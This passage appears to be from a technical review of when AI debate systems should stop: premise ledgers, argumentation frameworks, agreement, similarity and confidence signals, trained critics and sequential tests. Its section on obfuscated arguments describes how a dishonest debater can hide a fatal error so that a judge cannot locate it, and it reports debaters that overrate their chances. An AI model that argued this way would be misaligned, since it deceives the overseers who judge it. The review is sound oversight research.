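If the claim is about what the tool does in general, and not only about the original clinics, the rule becomes:

*V* = for the claim, if (P1 and P2 and P3) or (T1 and T2); otherwise against.

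Refuting P2 is no longer enough to reject the claim, because it removes only the first line of support and the trial could still establish the claim. The critic can stop with a verdict against the claim only after refuting at least one premise in each line. It can stop with a verdict for the claim once it has established every premise in one line, even if the other line is still open. For example, if the critic establishes every premise about the trial, it doesn't need to find out what the reminders did at the original clinics.

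The condition also suggests that, to keep the debate short, the critic should send the debaters to the weakest necessary premise first. Suppose that full argument would refute the original premises P1, P2 and P3 with probabilities 5%, 60% and 10%, independently. If the debaters take P2 first, then P3, then P1, they settle an average of 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.76 premises before the critic can stop. In the opposite order, the average is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.9, or about 2.8.

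The condition guarantees only that the open premises can't change the verdict. Existing marks may still be wrong, and new evidence could overturn one that looked safe.

Some premises may also stay open however long the debate runs. Chang and Chang state that if all the evidence is observational, no amount of debate can support a firmer causal conclusion than that evidence allows. For example, if every clinic in the original figures adopted the tool and the reminders in the same month, those figures couldn't separate the two effects, and more debate about them wouldn't resolve P2. Chang and Chang would let the evaluation end by deferring the question and naming the missing evidence, which here would be figures from clinics that had the tool but no reminders.

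### How errors compound

Suppose a claim needs five premises, and the critic marks each one correctly 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, the probability that all five marks are correct is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Otherwise, the probability could be anywhere from 75%, if no two errors ever occur in the same debate, to 95%, if all five always occur together.

A critic that works strictly from a ledger wrongly rejects true claims much more often than it wrongly upholds false ones. It upholds a true claim only if it marks all five premises correctly, so if its marks are independent, it wrongly rejects about 23% of true claims. If exactly one premise is false, the critic upholds the claim only by missing that premise and marking the other four correctly, which happens about 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.95⁴). To uphold 95% of true claims, it would need to mark each premise correctly 99% of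 the time.

Splitting premises into smaller ones helps only if the smaller ones are noticeably easier to judge. If each of the five premises becomes two, the critic has to be right 97.5% of the time on each half to get back to 77%.

Errors in splitting a claim into premises can spread further, because later steps rely on the split. Chowdhury and colleagues ran PROClaim three times on the same 120 claims, with accuracies of 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0%. In the worst run, they traced a bias in the retrieved evidence to how the model had split the claims, and the system then missed more of the false claims. The three final critics agreed with one another about as often as in the other runs, so their agreement rate did not reveal the problem.

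### Formal argumentation

Argumentation theory offers exact ways to compute the marks once a model has identified the arguments and objections. *On the Acceptability of Arguments* (Dung, 1995) reduces a dispute to a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. A set *S* defends an argument if *S* attacks everything that attacks it. Let *F*(*S*) be all the arguments that *S* defends. Applying *F* repeatedly, starting from the empty set, first gives the arguments that nothing attacks, then adds the arguments those defend, and so on. For a finite dispute, this process stops at the grounded extension, the most cautious set of arguments a reader could accept.

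Take three arguments from the clinic debate:

- A: the tool caused the fall.
- B: reminders began in the same month and could explain it.
- C: only 2% of patients had signed up for reminders.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so C is in. C defends A, so A is also in, and B is out. Now the side against adds D, that the sign-up figure leaves out patients whom the clinics enrolled automatically. The side in favor insists that the figure includes them, so C and D attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty and all four are undecided. The labels "in", "out" and "undecided" correspond to established, refuted and open.

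Chang and Chang give the example of an argument that schools should fund music lessons to raise maths scores, because pupils who take lessons score higher. Three objections attack it: family income could explain both, stronger pupils may be steered towards music, and experiments have mostly found no effect. One reply to the income objection is that some studies control for income, but this fails because the controls are partial. The original argument is therefore out, and it would be out even if the reply had succeeded, since the other two objections would still stand.

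Dung's method takes the list of attacks as given and accepts any argument that nobody attacks, however poor it is. It also doesn't specify how much proof an argument needs. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) adds this by giving each statement a proof standard. The weakest standard, a scintilla of evidence, requires one defensible argument in favour. A stricter standard requires the best argument in favour to outweigh the best one against, and the strictest requires that no defensible argument against remains.

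Carneades also divides premises by who has to prove them. An ordinary premise needs support from the side that relies on it. An assumption holds until somebody questions it. An exception defeats the argument only if the other side shows that it applies. In the clinic debate, P1 is naturally an ordinary premise and P3 an assumption, but P2 could be treated in two ways. If it is an ordinary premise, the side for the tool has to rule out the reminders. If "something else caused the fall" is an exception, the side against has to show that the reminders mattered. If there is no evidence about the reminders, the claim loses under the first treatment but can win under the second. The critic's designer should choose between them before the debate, because the choice can decide the verdict.

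Recent systems have language models build and score the graphs. Cao, Ho and colleagues (2026) do this to verify images and video, splitting each case into sections around single claims. They use a quantitative bipolar graph, in which arguments can support or attack one another and each has a numerical strength. In DF-QuAD, a common rule for graphs of this kind, an argument with base strength *b* and attackers of strength *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, but no supporters, ends with strength

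*b* × (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × …

If P2 starts at 0.5 and one objection has strength 0.4, P2 falls to 0.30. If the opposing debater words that objection in two ways and the model enters both as separate objections, P2 falls to 0.18. A critic using such a graph has to merge repeated objections first, and it still needs a threshold below which P2 counts as refuted.

### Premises that nobody states

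A ledger can list only the premises that somebody has noticed. In the earlier case where the clinics changed their definition of a missed appointment, the claim could be false even if P1, P2 and P3 passed every check.

Ku, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid*, tested whether copies of GPT-4o-mini can recognise a missing premise. Each of 444 questions gave a claim, a reason and two candidate premises, only one of which properly connected the reason to the claim. In one question, the claim was that young people's votes matter and the reason was that all votes matter. The candidate premises were that many young people vote and that many don't.

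| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model, no debate | 79.3% |
| Debaters choose their premise, take turns | 86.9% |
| Debaters choose, write at the same time | 84.5% |
| Assigned premises, take turns | 69.8% |
| Assigned premises, write at the same time | 72.1% |

Debate helped when the models could choose what to defend and hurt when they couldn't, which is discouraging for systems that assign sides. But the experiment had no critic, and Ku and colleagues counted a debate as wrong if the two debaters didn't agree within ten rounds. A debate could therefore be marked wrong even when an assigned debater was right to keep its position, while a critic reading the same transcript might have chosen correctly. The test was also easier than a real debate, where nobody supplies two candidates.

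Chang and Chang suggest recording whether the arguer stated each premise, supplied it when asked, or left the evaluator to reconstruct it. This would be useful in a ledger because the debater might not defend a premise that the critic made up to fill a gap. The critic should ask the debater about such a premise before marking it.

### Obfuscated arguments

A more serious problem arises when all the premises are on the list and one of them is false, but nobody can tell which. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. Even after fixing several faults in the rules, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem, had no fix for it, and thought it might limit what debate can achieve.

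Suppose a debater falsely claims that a very large number is prime. The debater divides the possible divisors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and, for each range, offers the premise that it contains no divisor. If the number is the product of two large primes, exactly one premise is false. The opposing debater can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a divisor. Finding the false premise means factoring the number, which may take more time than either debater has.

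A critic that examined ten of the ranges at random would have a 1% chance of picking the false one. If it marked a premise as established whenever no one could find a flaw in it, it would uphold a false claim. In this example the critic could run the quick test itself, but most subjects have no such test. The opposing debater may have good reason to think the conclusion is false but no way to prove it to the critic.

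Irving and colleagues' prime-counting game avoids this because its debaters play perfectly, so the honest one always knows which half contains the error. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one doesn't need to know where its own error is.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offer a partial answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true, and doesn't have to find a false one. The prover then picks one of these estimates and asserts that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches a question the judge can answer. The prover gains the size of the estimate's error if it named the right direction, and loses if it named the wrong one.

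With the 1,000 ranges, the estimator can give each premise a probability of 99.9%. If the prover doesn't know which range holds the divisor, it can only pick a premise blindly. If it asserts that the estimate is too low, it gains 0.001 when the premise is true, which has probability 0.999, and loses 0.999 when the premise is false, which has probability 0.001, so its expected gain is zero. The estimator has still weakened the argument without finding its error, because the argument needs all 1,000 premises, and if they were independent, the chance that all were true would be only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

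The general proof is similar. It requires that the prover can't tell the estimator's answers from the truth by any test it can run. The prover's expected gain in each round is then below some small number δ, so its expected gain over *d* rounds is below *d*δ, apart from a term for the opening move.

The guarantee's most restrictive condition is stability, which means that small changes in the estimates must barely change the probability of the main claim. The argument about ranges is far from stable, because raising each estimate from 99.9% to 99.99% would raise the combined probability from 37% to about 90%. A true claim whose only support is a long chain of necessary premises therefore gets no guarantee. The guarantee also requires an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's, a judge that answers the final small questions correctly, and training that produces debaters that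 play close to their best. The theorem doesn't show that current models meet these conditions.

A critic with a ledger should leave a premise open when the only thing in its favour is that nobody has found a fault in it. With an obfuscated argument, the stopping condition would then never be met, and the debate would run to its last round. That takes a lot of compute, but it is better than an early verdict for the side with the longest argument.

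### Systems that stop on settled premises

PROClaim comes closest to implementing the whole idea. After each round, a model that Chowdhury and colleagues also call the critic scores both sides from 0 to 1 on logic, evidence and rebuttal. It lists unresolved premises, suggests what each side should look for next, and can declare the debate resolved. Three models, including the one that acts as critic, then decide the verdict by majority vote.

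The rule is looser than the exact stopping condition. According to the paper, the critic ends the debate once all key premises have been "addressed", but a debater can address a premise without settling it. The published prompt gives the critic the claim, the round number and a summary of recent turns, but not the list of premises the system made earlier. It also doesn't define "resolved" or tell the critic to consider whether the open premises could still change the verdict.

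The critic's declaration ended only 23 of 360 debates (6.4%). Nearly all the others ended because the debaters' scores for their own performance had levelled off or because another model, acting as presiding judge, stopped the debate. In the debate about heart muscle damage, the presiding judge stopped it in the third round, and the final critics then correctly rejected the claim by two votes to one.

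Overall accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 71.7% for a simpler debate and 85.8% for a single call to GPT-5-mini with retrieved evidence. These figures don't measure whether stopping on resolved premises helps. Chowdhury and colleagues removed four parts of the system one at a time but kept the critic on in every test. The version without repeated retrieval also turned off adaptive stopping and capped debates at three rounds. Its accuracy fell by 7.5 points, but the loss of evidence could account for the whole drop.

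Other systems have only part of the rule. In *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), the critic identifies the main points of contention after each round, but it stops when they no longer change, which can happen while the dispute is still unsettled. Chang and Chang propose accepting a claim only when no severe objection to it remains unresolved, but they don't test this.

Hu and colleagues come closest to an ablation. Their critic learned when to stop through training and keeps no ledger. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the trained critic scored 83.8% when it chose both the stopping point and the answer. When it chose only the stopping point and a judge model gave the answer, accuracy was 80.4%, barely above the 79.8% of an untrained critic doing both jobs. To test the premise rule itself, researchers would need to let debates continue after the critic had declared them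 resolved, then count how often the verdict changed and how often it improved.

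## Which signals do existing systems use to end a debate?

Few systems track premises. Most end a debate based on a signal that is easier to compute, such as the critic's stated preference, agreement between the debaters, or scores that have stopped changing. None of these directly shows that the points deciding the question are settled, so each relies on an assumption that can be false.

### The critic declares a preference

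In Liang and colleagues' system, the critic reports after each round whether it clearly prefers one answer. If it does, it gives its reasons and the debate ends. If it doesn't, the debaters take another turn. At the round limit, the critic has to extract an answer from the transcript even if it has no clear preference.

Ending a debate when the critic is sure relies on the critic's opinion at one moment. It assumes that the critic becomes sure only when the arguments justify it, but a critic can also become sure too early, before one side has answered an objection.

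Prompted critics can stop too late as well. Before training the *Meta-Moderator* critic, Hu, Wan and colleagues tried it with a prompt alone. The prompt told it to continue or stop based on the debaters' arguments, with no further criteria, and it often used nearly all five available rounds. In one debate, both debaters began with the correct answer, "friendship", but the critic let them continue. One debater then argued that none of the options fitted and switched to "luxury", after which the critic stopped the debate and returned a wrong answer.

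*Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) describes listening models that interrupt too early. Every 16 tokens, the listener decides whether to cut off the speaker. In a meeting-scheduling task, the prompted listener cut in after the first 16 tokens 87.6% of the time, although a typical message was almost four times as long. It missed information it needed, and the average conversation grew from 11.5 messages to 15. In a guessing game, a GPT-4o listener usually rated its understanding as good or full even when its guess was wrong. These tasks weren't debates, but a debate critic that misjudges how much it has understood would have the same problem.

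Results for Liang and colleagues' whole system also conflict. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, ran it with Gemini 2.0 Flash on five benchmarks, most of which involved picking the better of two responses. It scored below a single model on four of them. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, also used Gemini 2.0 Flash and found that the system beat a single model on all six question-answering benchmarks they tested. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the stopping signal.

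### The debaters agree

When debaters can change their answers, as in Du and colleagues' system, a program can stop the debate as soon as the answers match. This check takes little computation and needs no critic. But it is reliable only if the debaters agree because of the evidence, rather than because they share a mistake or one has given in to the other. The check is of little use when a system assigns the debaters opposite sides, because they rarely concede.

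Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-MAD*, add a check on the quality of the answers. Two debaters examine a factual claim, one using a store of Wikipedia articles and the other a live web search. Each concludes that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or isn't sufficient. The debate ends early only if they reach the same conclusion and both pass two thresholds:

- **Faithfulness, 0.7.** A model splits the debater's answer into factual statements and checks each against the documents the debater retrieved. The score is the share that the documents support, so three supported statements out of four give 0.75.
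- **Answer relevance, 0.8.** A model writes several questions that the answer could be answering. The score is their average similarity to the original question, computed from numerical representations of the text.

If the debaters don't meet these conditions by the last round, a critic decides from the transcript and the scores.

The checks catch an answer that ignores its sources or goes off topic. They don't test whether the sources are right, so two debaters who faithfully repeat the same false report will pass. Jeong and colleagues chose the thresholds from the distribution of scores, which shows how many answers will pass but not how often a debate that passes ends with the right verdict.

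Their pseudocode also differs from their description. The description requires each round's scores to clear the thresholds, but the pseudocode adds each round's scores to a running total and compares that total with the thresholds. If the pseudocode is taken literally, a debater who scores 0.4 for faithfulness in each of two rounds would reach 0.8 and pass.

The rule also treats agreement in the first round the same as agreement in the third, although first-round agreement is stronger evidence. In the first round, the debaters use different search tools and haven't read each other's answers. After that, they see each other's answers and are prompted to reach a consensus.

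### The debate repeats itself

Another approach is to end a debate early if a new turn is too similar to an earlier one. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this signal in debates about whether a chatbot's reply to a harmful request was itself harmful. These debates also end early if both debaters give the same risk level.

They measure similarity with the Ratcliff–Obershelp method, which finds the longest run of characters that two texts share, then looks for further shared runs on either side of it. If the shared runs contain *M* characters and the two texts contain *T* characters in total, the similarity is 2*M*/*T*. The threshold is 0.85.

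Character similarity is a poor measure of whether a turn adds anything. In the clinic debate, the turns "The reminders reached 2% of patients." and "The reminders reached 82% of patients." differ by one character and have a similarity of 0.99, so the rule would end the debate just as a debater corrected a decisive figure. The rule would also treat a repeated point as new if the debater reworded it.

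Lin and colleagues don't report how often each rule ended a debate, but judging by their costs, many debates probably ended before they reached the maximum number of rounds. Raising the maximum from no rounds to one added $1.63 per 10,000 cases. Allowing a second round added $0.73, a third $0.53, a fourth $0.23 and a fifth $0.30. If every debate had continued to the maximum, later rounds should have added more than earlier ones, because the models have a longer transcript to read.

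In *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, Chang and Chang (2025) use a broader version of this signal. Their controller tracks how much the debaters disagree, how much their evidence overlaps, and the quality of the evidence and arguments. It ends the debate when further rounds bring little improvement. These measures should handle rewording better than a character match does. However, the controller also instructs the debaters to be less contentious as the debate proceeds, so some of the fall in disagreement may come from those instructions. Hu, Wan and colleagues object that such controllers still depend on signals and cut-offs people chose in advance.

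Systems that end a debate when it repeats itself or plateaus treat it as finished, though it may only be stuck. Ending it may still be sensible, because another round would probably be wasted, but the critic shouldn't count the lack of progress as evidence for either side.

### The debaters' own confidence

The debaters could also rate their own performance, and a system such as Chowdhury and colleagues' can stop the debate when these ratings level off. This assumes that a debater's ratings reflect whether it is losing, or at least whether anything is changing.

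*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* gives strong reason to doubt this. Ten models held 60 debates on six policy motions, with three speeches per side. After each speech, the model that wrote it privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. The average was 72.9% after the opening speeches, before either side had read the other's case. It rose to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the final speeches.

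Since only one side can win, the two sides' estimates of their own chances should add up to 100%. By the end they added up to about 167% on average, and in 61.7% of debates both sides put their own chance above 75%. Differences in skill can't explain this, because average confidence also rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%, when a model debated an identical copy of itself. Even when the researchers told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

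A rule that waits for one side to lose confidence would therefore seldom end a debate. Stopping when a debater is confident would end most debates, often with both debaters expecting to win. Waiting for confidence to level off is also a problem because confidence was still rising after the last speeches, and nothing in the results suggests that it would level off once the question had been answered.

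The difference between the two sides' confidence might still be informative, even if both sides are overconfident. The study couldn't test this because it had no reliable record of who won. Its AI critics disagreed with one another, and a critic sometimes gave different verdicts on identical debates. Prompting each debater to consider how it could lose limited the average rise in confidence to about three points, but confidence still began at 67%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may rate themselves more accurately. A designer would need to check that before using their ratings to stop a debate.

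### Token probabilities, and whether to debate at all

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and a program can read these without asking the model how sure it is. A common confidence score is the average of their logarithms. Converted back to a probability, this is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

confidence = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p_n*)^(1/*n*)

The confidence score measures how predictable the wording was, which can differ greatly from how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose nine tokens in a ten-token answer each have a probability of 0.99, and the token that decides the answer has a probability of 0.5. The score is 0.92, even though the model was evenly split on the deciding token. Using only that token's probability prevents the other tokens from raising the score, but a model can also be sure of a wrong answer.

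*Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* gives more support for using token probabilities as a signal, but its evaluator ignored correctness, so the result doesn't show that a critic can use them to judge when it has the right answer.

Some systems use a model's confidence to decide whether to hold a debate at all. One of them, DOWN, has one model answer first and starts a debate only if that model's confidence is below a threshold. Fan and colleagues, who compare DOWN with their own later system, iMAD, found that wrong answers often had high confidence scores, sometimes higher than those of right answers. They tested scores from several prompting methods, so their result is stronger evidence against confidence scores in general than against token probabilities in particular.

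iMAD instead looks for signs of hesitation:

1. One model answers the question with its reasoning, argues for a plausible alternative, and states its confidence in each.
2. A program extracts 41 features from the text, such as hedging words, contrasts and readability.
3. A small neural network combines the features with the confidence score into a number between 0 and 1. A low number suggests an error that a debate could correct.
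4. If the number is below 0.7, the system holds a debate. Otherwise it returns the first answer.

The table shows accuracy with Gemini 2.0 Flash and, in brackets, the average number of tokens per question. MedQA is a set of medical exam questions, and "always debate" means Liang and colleagues' system.

| Benchmark | One model | Always debate | DOWN | iMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.6% (653) | 81.9% (4,034) | 79.2% (1,161) | 82.0% (1,300) |
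| MMLU | 86.8% (764) | 89.5% (3,348) | 88.3% (901) | 89.2% (1,010) |
| GSM8K | 71.3% (618) | 76.4% (3,446) | 72.6% (812) | 84.8% (1,025) |

iMAD can beat a system that always debates because debates also spoil right answers. On MedQA, debating every question corrected 11.9% of the answers and spoiled 6.6%. iMAD held debates on only 13.5% of the questions. These included 60% of the errors that a debate would correct and only 9% of those it wouldn't.

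The gain on GSM8K may be partly due to a weak baseline. Gemini 2.0 Flash's 71.3% is surprisingly low, given that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 83.4% on 500 GSM8K questions in the *Meta-Moderator* experiments. Fan and colleagues capped outputs at 512 tokens, which may have cut off some of Gemini's working.

iMAD also depends on the first model noticing that something could be wrong. If a model accepts the clinic figures and its self-critique never mentions the reminders, its answer may show little hesitation. The system would then skip the debate in which an opposing debater might have raised them.

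### Votes and scores that stop changing

Another simple rule, for a panel of critics, is to end the debate once no critic has changed its vote for a round or two. A steady vote may not reflect settled evidence, because a vote records only which side a critic prefers. If every critic's confidence in the side against the tool falls from 90% to 55%, the vote is still unanimous, but one more good argument could reverse it. Votes can also hold steady because the last round contained nothing new, or because the critics read one another's votes and conform. D3's stopping rule, which is based on the difference between side scores, has a similar weakness.

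Hu, Tan and colleagues developed a statistical version. Seven copies of a model act as critics and judge, for example, which of two responses to a question is better. Each gives a verdict and reasons, reads the others' verdicts and reasons, and votes again, for up to ten rounds. Their stopping method looks at many such panels at once:

1. After round *t*, count how many of the seven critics are right on each question. This gives one number from 0 to 7 per question.
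2. Fit a curve to these counts, using a mixture of two Beta-Binomial distributions.
3. From the fitted curve, work out how the critics' underlying rate of being right, *ψ*, is distributed across questions. Let *F_t*(*ψ*) be the share of questions with a rate of *ψ* or less.
4. Compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the previous round, which is the largest gap between the two curves: *D_t* = max |*F_t*(*ψ*) − *F_{t−1}*(*ψ*)|.
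5. Stop when this distance has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

A binomial distribution would fit poorly in step 2 because it assumes that critics vote independently and have the same chance of being right on every question. Under those assumptions, if each critic were right half the time, all seven would be right on fewer than 1% of questions. A Beta-Binomial distribution lets the chance vary between questions. Its two parameters, *α* and *β*, set the average chance, *α*/(*α* + *β*), and how widely it varies. With *α* = *β* = 0.1, the average is still one half, but all seven critics are right on about 40% of questions and all seven are wrong on another 40%.

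The mixture combines two of these distributions:

*w* × BB(7, *α*₁, *β*₁) + (1 − *w*) × BB(7, *α*₂, *β*₂)

One distribution might describe the questions that the panel finds easy and the other those it finds hard, with *w* as the share of easy questions. Expectation–maximisation, a standard procedure, finds the five parameters by alternating between estimating which distribution each count came from and adjusting the parameters to match.

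As an example of step 4, suppose 30% of questions have a rate of one half or less on one round's fitted curve, and 34% do on the next round's. If the curves differ by less at every other rate, the distance is 0.04, which is below the threshold.

Across 22 combinations of model and benchmark, the method stopped after 2 to 8 of the 10 rounds and lost at most 1.03 points of accuracy compared with running all ten. The threshold had a moderate effect. On JudgeBench, a set of paired responses with known winners, debates with Gemini 2.0 Flash never stopped early at a threshold of 0.01, stopped after six rounds at 0.05, and stopped after four at 0.20.

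With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the much simpler rule of always running three rounds did almost as well as the adaptive method, scoring within 0.61 points of it on all six benchmarks. The adaptive method took between four and eight rounds, so it needed more computation, although Hu, Tan and colleagues describe it as using fewer rounds.

As published, the method also can't decide when to end a single new debate. Step 1 counts correct verdicts, which requires knowing the right answers. Step 2 needs many questions, because one count can't determine five parameters. The method therefore gives one stopping point for a whole batch, so it is better suited to choosing in advance how many rounds to use for a type of question. A designer could count votes for one of the two responses instead of correct votes, which would remove the need for known answers, but the method would still need a batch of questions.

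Comparing whole distributions can hide changes in individual debates. If 10% of panels switch from unanimously right to unanimously wrong while another 10% switch the other way, the overall counts stay the same and the distance between the distributions is zero, even though a fifth of the verdicts have changed.

A panel can also settle on a wrong verdict. On JudgeBench, by round 2, the seven critics in most panels were either all right or all wrong. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the method stopped after round 6 at 67.7% accuracy, so nearly a third of the verdicts were wrong when the distribution had settled.

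### A learned decision

Hu, Wan and colleagues trained their critic to decide when to stop, instead of choosing a signal by hand. After each round, the critic receives the question and the debaters' latest responses, but not the earlier rounds unless the debaters summarise them. It then either continues the debate or stops it and gives an answer.

For training, they recorded debates on 1,000 questions with known answers and turned each round into a separate exercise. The critic tried eight decisions per exercise, and the training made those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward has three parts:

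- **Format:** 1 point for a decision in the required form, or half a point for stopping without a marked answer.
- **Control:** 1 point for stopping when at least one debater currently has the right answer, or for continuing when neither does.
- **Answer:** 1 point for stopping with the right answer.

For decisions in the required form, the totals are:

| Does a debater have the right answer? | Stop, right answer | Stop, wrong answer | Continue |
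|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| No | 2 | 1 | 2 |

When a debater already has the right answer, the critic gets a higher reward for stopping and choosing wrongly than for continuing. It gets no reward for waiting until it can identify the right answer.

This would be a serious fault in a debate with assigned sides. If one debater defends "yes" and the other "no", one of them has the right answer from the start, so the critic would always get the highest reward by stopping after the first round. Training a critic for these debates would require a different control reward, perhaps one based on whether later rounds would improve the critic's verdict.

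The debaters in these experiments could choose and change their answers. The table shows accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B in every role. AMC and MATH500 are sets of competition maths problems, and AMC has only 83 questions. In the last row, the trained critic decides when to stop and a prompted critic chooses the answer.

| Method | GSM8K | AMC | MATH500 | StrategyQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, step-by-step reasoning | 83.4% | 16.9% | 33.6% | 67.4% | 62.6% |
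| Debate, majority vote | 79.0% | 25.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% | 61.8% |
| Debate, consensus | 81.8% | 22.9% | 27.2% | 69.8% | 64.0% |
| Debate, prompted critic | 80.0% | 25.3% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 62.0% |
| Debate, trained critic | 83.8% | 27.7% | 35.8% | 72.0% | 67.2% |
| Trained stopping, prompted answer | 80.4% | 27.7% | 33.6% | 66.8% | 62.2% |

With two debaters, the trained critic had the highest score on every benchmark, but majority voting is a weak baseline in that setup because two debaters who disagree can't form a majority. With three debaters, the trained critic still beat voting on all five benchmarks but scored slightly below the prompted critic on AMC, 22.9% to 24.1%.

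The trained critic compares less favorably with a single model. On GSM8K, its lead of 0.4 points is two questions out of 500, and the debate used about 3,500 tokens per question against 336. On MMLU, the lead was 4.6 points for about eight times as many tokens. On some benchmarks, debates used far fewer tokens after training. The same critic without training used more than 22,000 tokens per question on MMLU. On AMC, training raised the average from about 8,600 tokens to 12,800, possibly because the critic learned to spend longer on hard problems.

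The last row helps separate the effect of deciding when to stop from the effect of choosing the answer. Compared with using a prompted critic for both, learned stopping added 3.8 points on StrategyQA and two questions on AMC, and made almost no difference elsewhere. Most of the trained critic's advantage therefore comes from stopping and choosing the answer together, rather than from better timing alone.

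*Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* trains the stopping decision using simulations of how the conversation would continue. It runs several simulations from each point where a listener could cut in, and labels an interruption as good if it reduces the total number of tokens without reducing success. This addresses the main gap in the *Meta-Moderator* reward, which does not account for what would have happened next.

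The experiment used debates about 100 difficult exam questions, with one debater arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. With an 8B critic, training cut the tokens per debate by 48.9%, from 1,531 to 782. Asking the debaters to be concise cut them to 829 without any training. The critic's accuracy was 52.0% without interruptions and 58.3% after training, while guessing would give 50%. Because its verdicts were so close to chance, the experiment can't show how much useful argument the interruptions removed. A 70B critic was more accurate, but its accuracy was 65.7% both with training and with the request for concise speeches, which used 806 and 847 tokens respectively.

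## How can a stopping threshold be set from the critic's scores?

Most stopping signals depend on a cut-off, such as a similarity of 0.85, which designers often choose by judgment. A threshold that came with an error rate would be better, because designers could decide how many debates can end early with the wrong verdict and then set the score the critic has to reach.

### Why repeated checking raises the error rate

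Suppose a critic checks a debate after every round and has a 5% chance of wrongly stopping it each time. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one wrong stop is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, over five rounds and about 34% over eight. Checks on the same debate are usually related, so the true figure for five rounds could be anywhere from 5% to 25%, as with a critic's marks on five premises. A designer who tests a threshold on one round but applies it after every round should expect more wrong stops than the test showed.

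Researchers who check an experiment while the data are still coming in have the same problem. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, explains that stopping at the first significant result from an ordinary test can produce a false positive 100% of the time if the data never run out. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys with no real effect and tested the results after every 10 respondents. Ordinary tests gave far too many false positives, while a test designed for repeated checking kept the false positive rate below 5%.

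Debates have few rounds, but the problem still arises. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three models debate multiple-choice questions and state a probability for each answer. After each round, their system lists the answers that are still plausible. At any round chosen in advance, the list contains the right answer about 95% of the time. The researchers point out that this guarantee doesn't cover stopping at the first round in which only one answer remains. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, when only one answer remained after the first round, it was right 91.0% of the time, compared with 80.7% when this first happened in the third round. Some of that drop is probably because harder questions took more rounds.

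The simplest way to limit the total chance of a wrong stop is to divide the permitted error among the checks. If each of five checks has at most a 1% chance of a wrong stop, the total can't exceed 5%, whether or not the checks are independent. This makes the threshold stricter in every round, so some debates will run longer than they need to.

### Wald's test

The classical remedy is the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald (1945) introduced in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. It compares two hypotheses, *H*₀ and *H*₁, and needs to know how likely each possible score is under each of them. Call these distributions *f*₀ and *f*₁. After round *R*, the test adds up the evidence from all the scores so far:

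*Λ_R* = log[*f*₁(*s*₁)/*f*₀(*s*₁)] + … + log[*f*₁(*s_R*)/*f*₀(*s_R*)]

Each term is a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the score is more likely under *H*₁ and negative if it is more likely under *H*₀. The designer chooses two error rates, *α* for accepting *H*₁ when *H*₀ is true and *β* for the reverse. These set the two boundaries:

- accept *H*₁ and stop if *Λ_R* ≥ log((1 − *β*)/*α*)
- accept *H*₀ and stop if *Λ_R* ≤ log(*β*/(1 − *α*))
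- otherwise, continue

With both error rates at 5%, the boundaries are ±ln 19, or about ±2.94. The test stops once the scores are 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. In a debate, the designer also has to cap the number of rounds, and the guarantee doesn't cover a verdict returned at the cap.

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) compares such a test with one that uses a fixed sample. To tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with 5% error rates, the best fixed-sample test needs 280 tosses. The sequential test needs about 138 on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it is biased. It multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for each head and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for each tail. The book uses a stopping threshold of 20 instead of 19 because Wald's boundaries are approximate and the stricter one guarantees the error rate. The difference is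 small on the log scale (3.00 against 2.94).

### Agreement as the input

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) applies the test to debates without assigned sides. After each round, a critic, which Morandi calls a judge, scores from 0 to 1 how closely the debaters' latest positions agree. *H*₀ is that the debaters haven't converged, and *H*₁ is that they have.

The paper's worked example describes the scores with Beta distributions, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. A Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). For debates that haven't converged, the example uses Beta(3.5, 6), with a mean of 0.37. For debates that have, it uses Beta(6, 3), with a mean of 0.67. A score of *s* then adds

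−0.577 + 2.5 log *s* − 3 log(1 − *s*)

to the running total. For several scores, that gives:

| Score | Added to the total |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | −3.93 |
| 0.30 | −2.52 |
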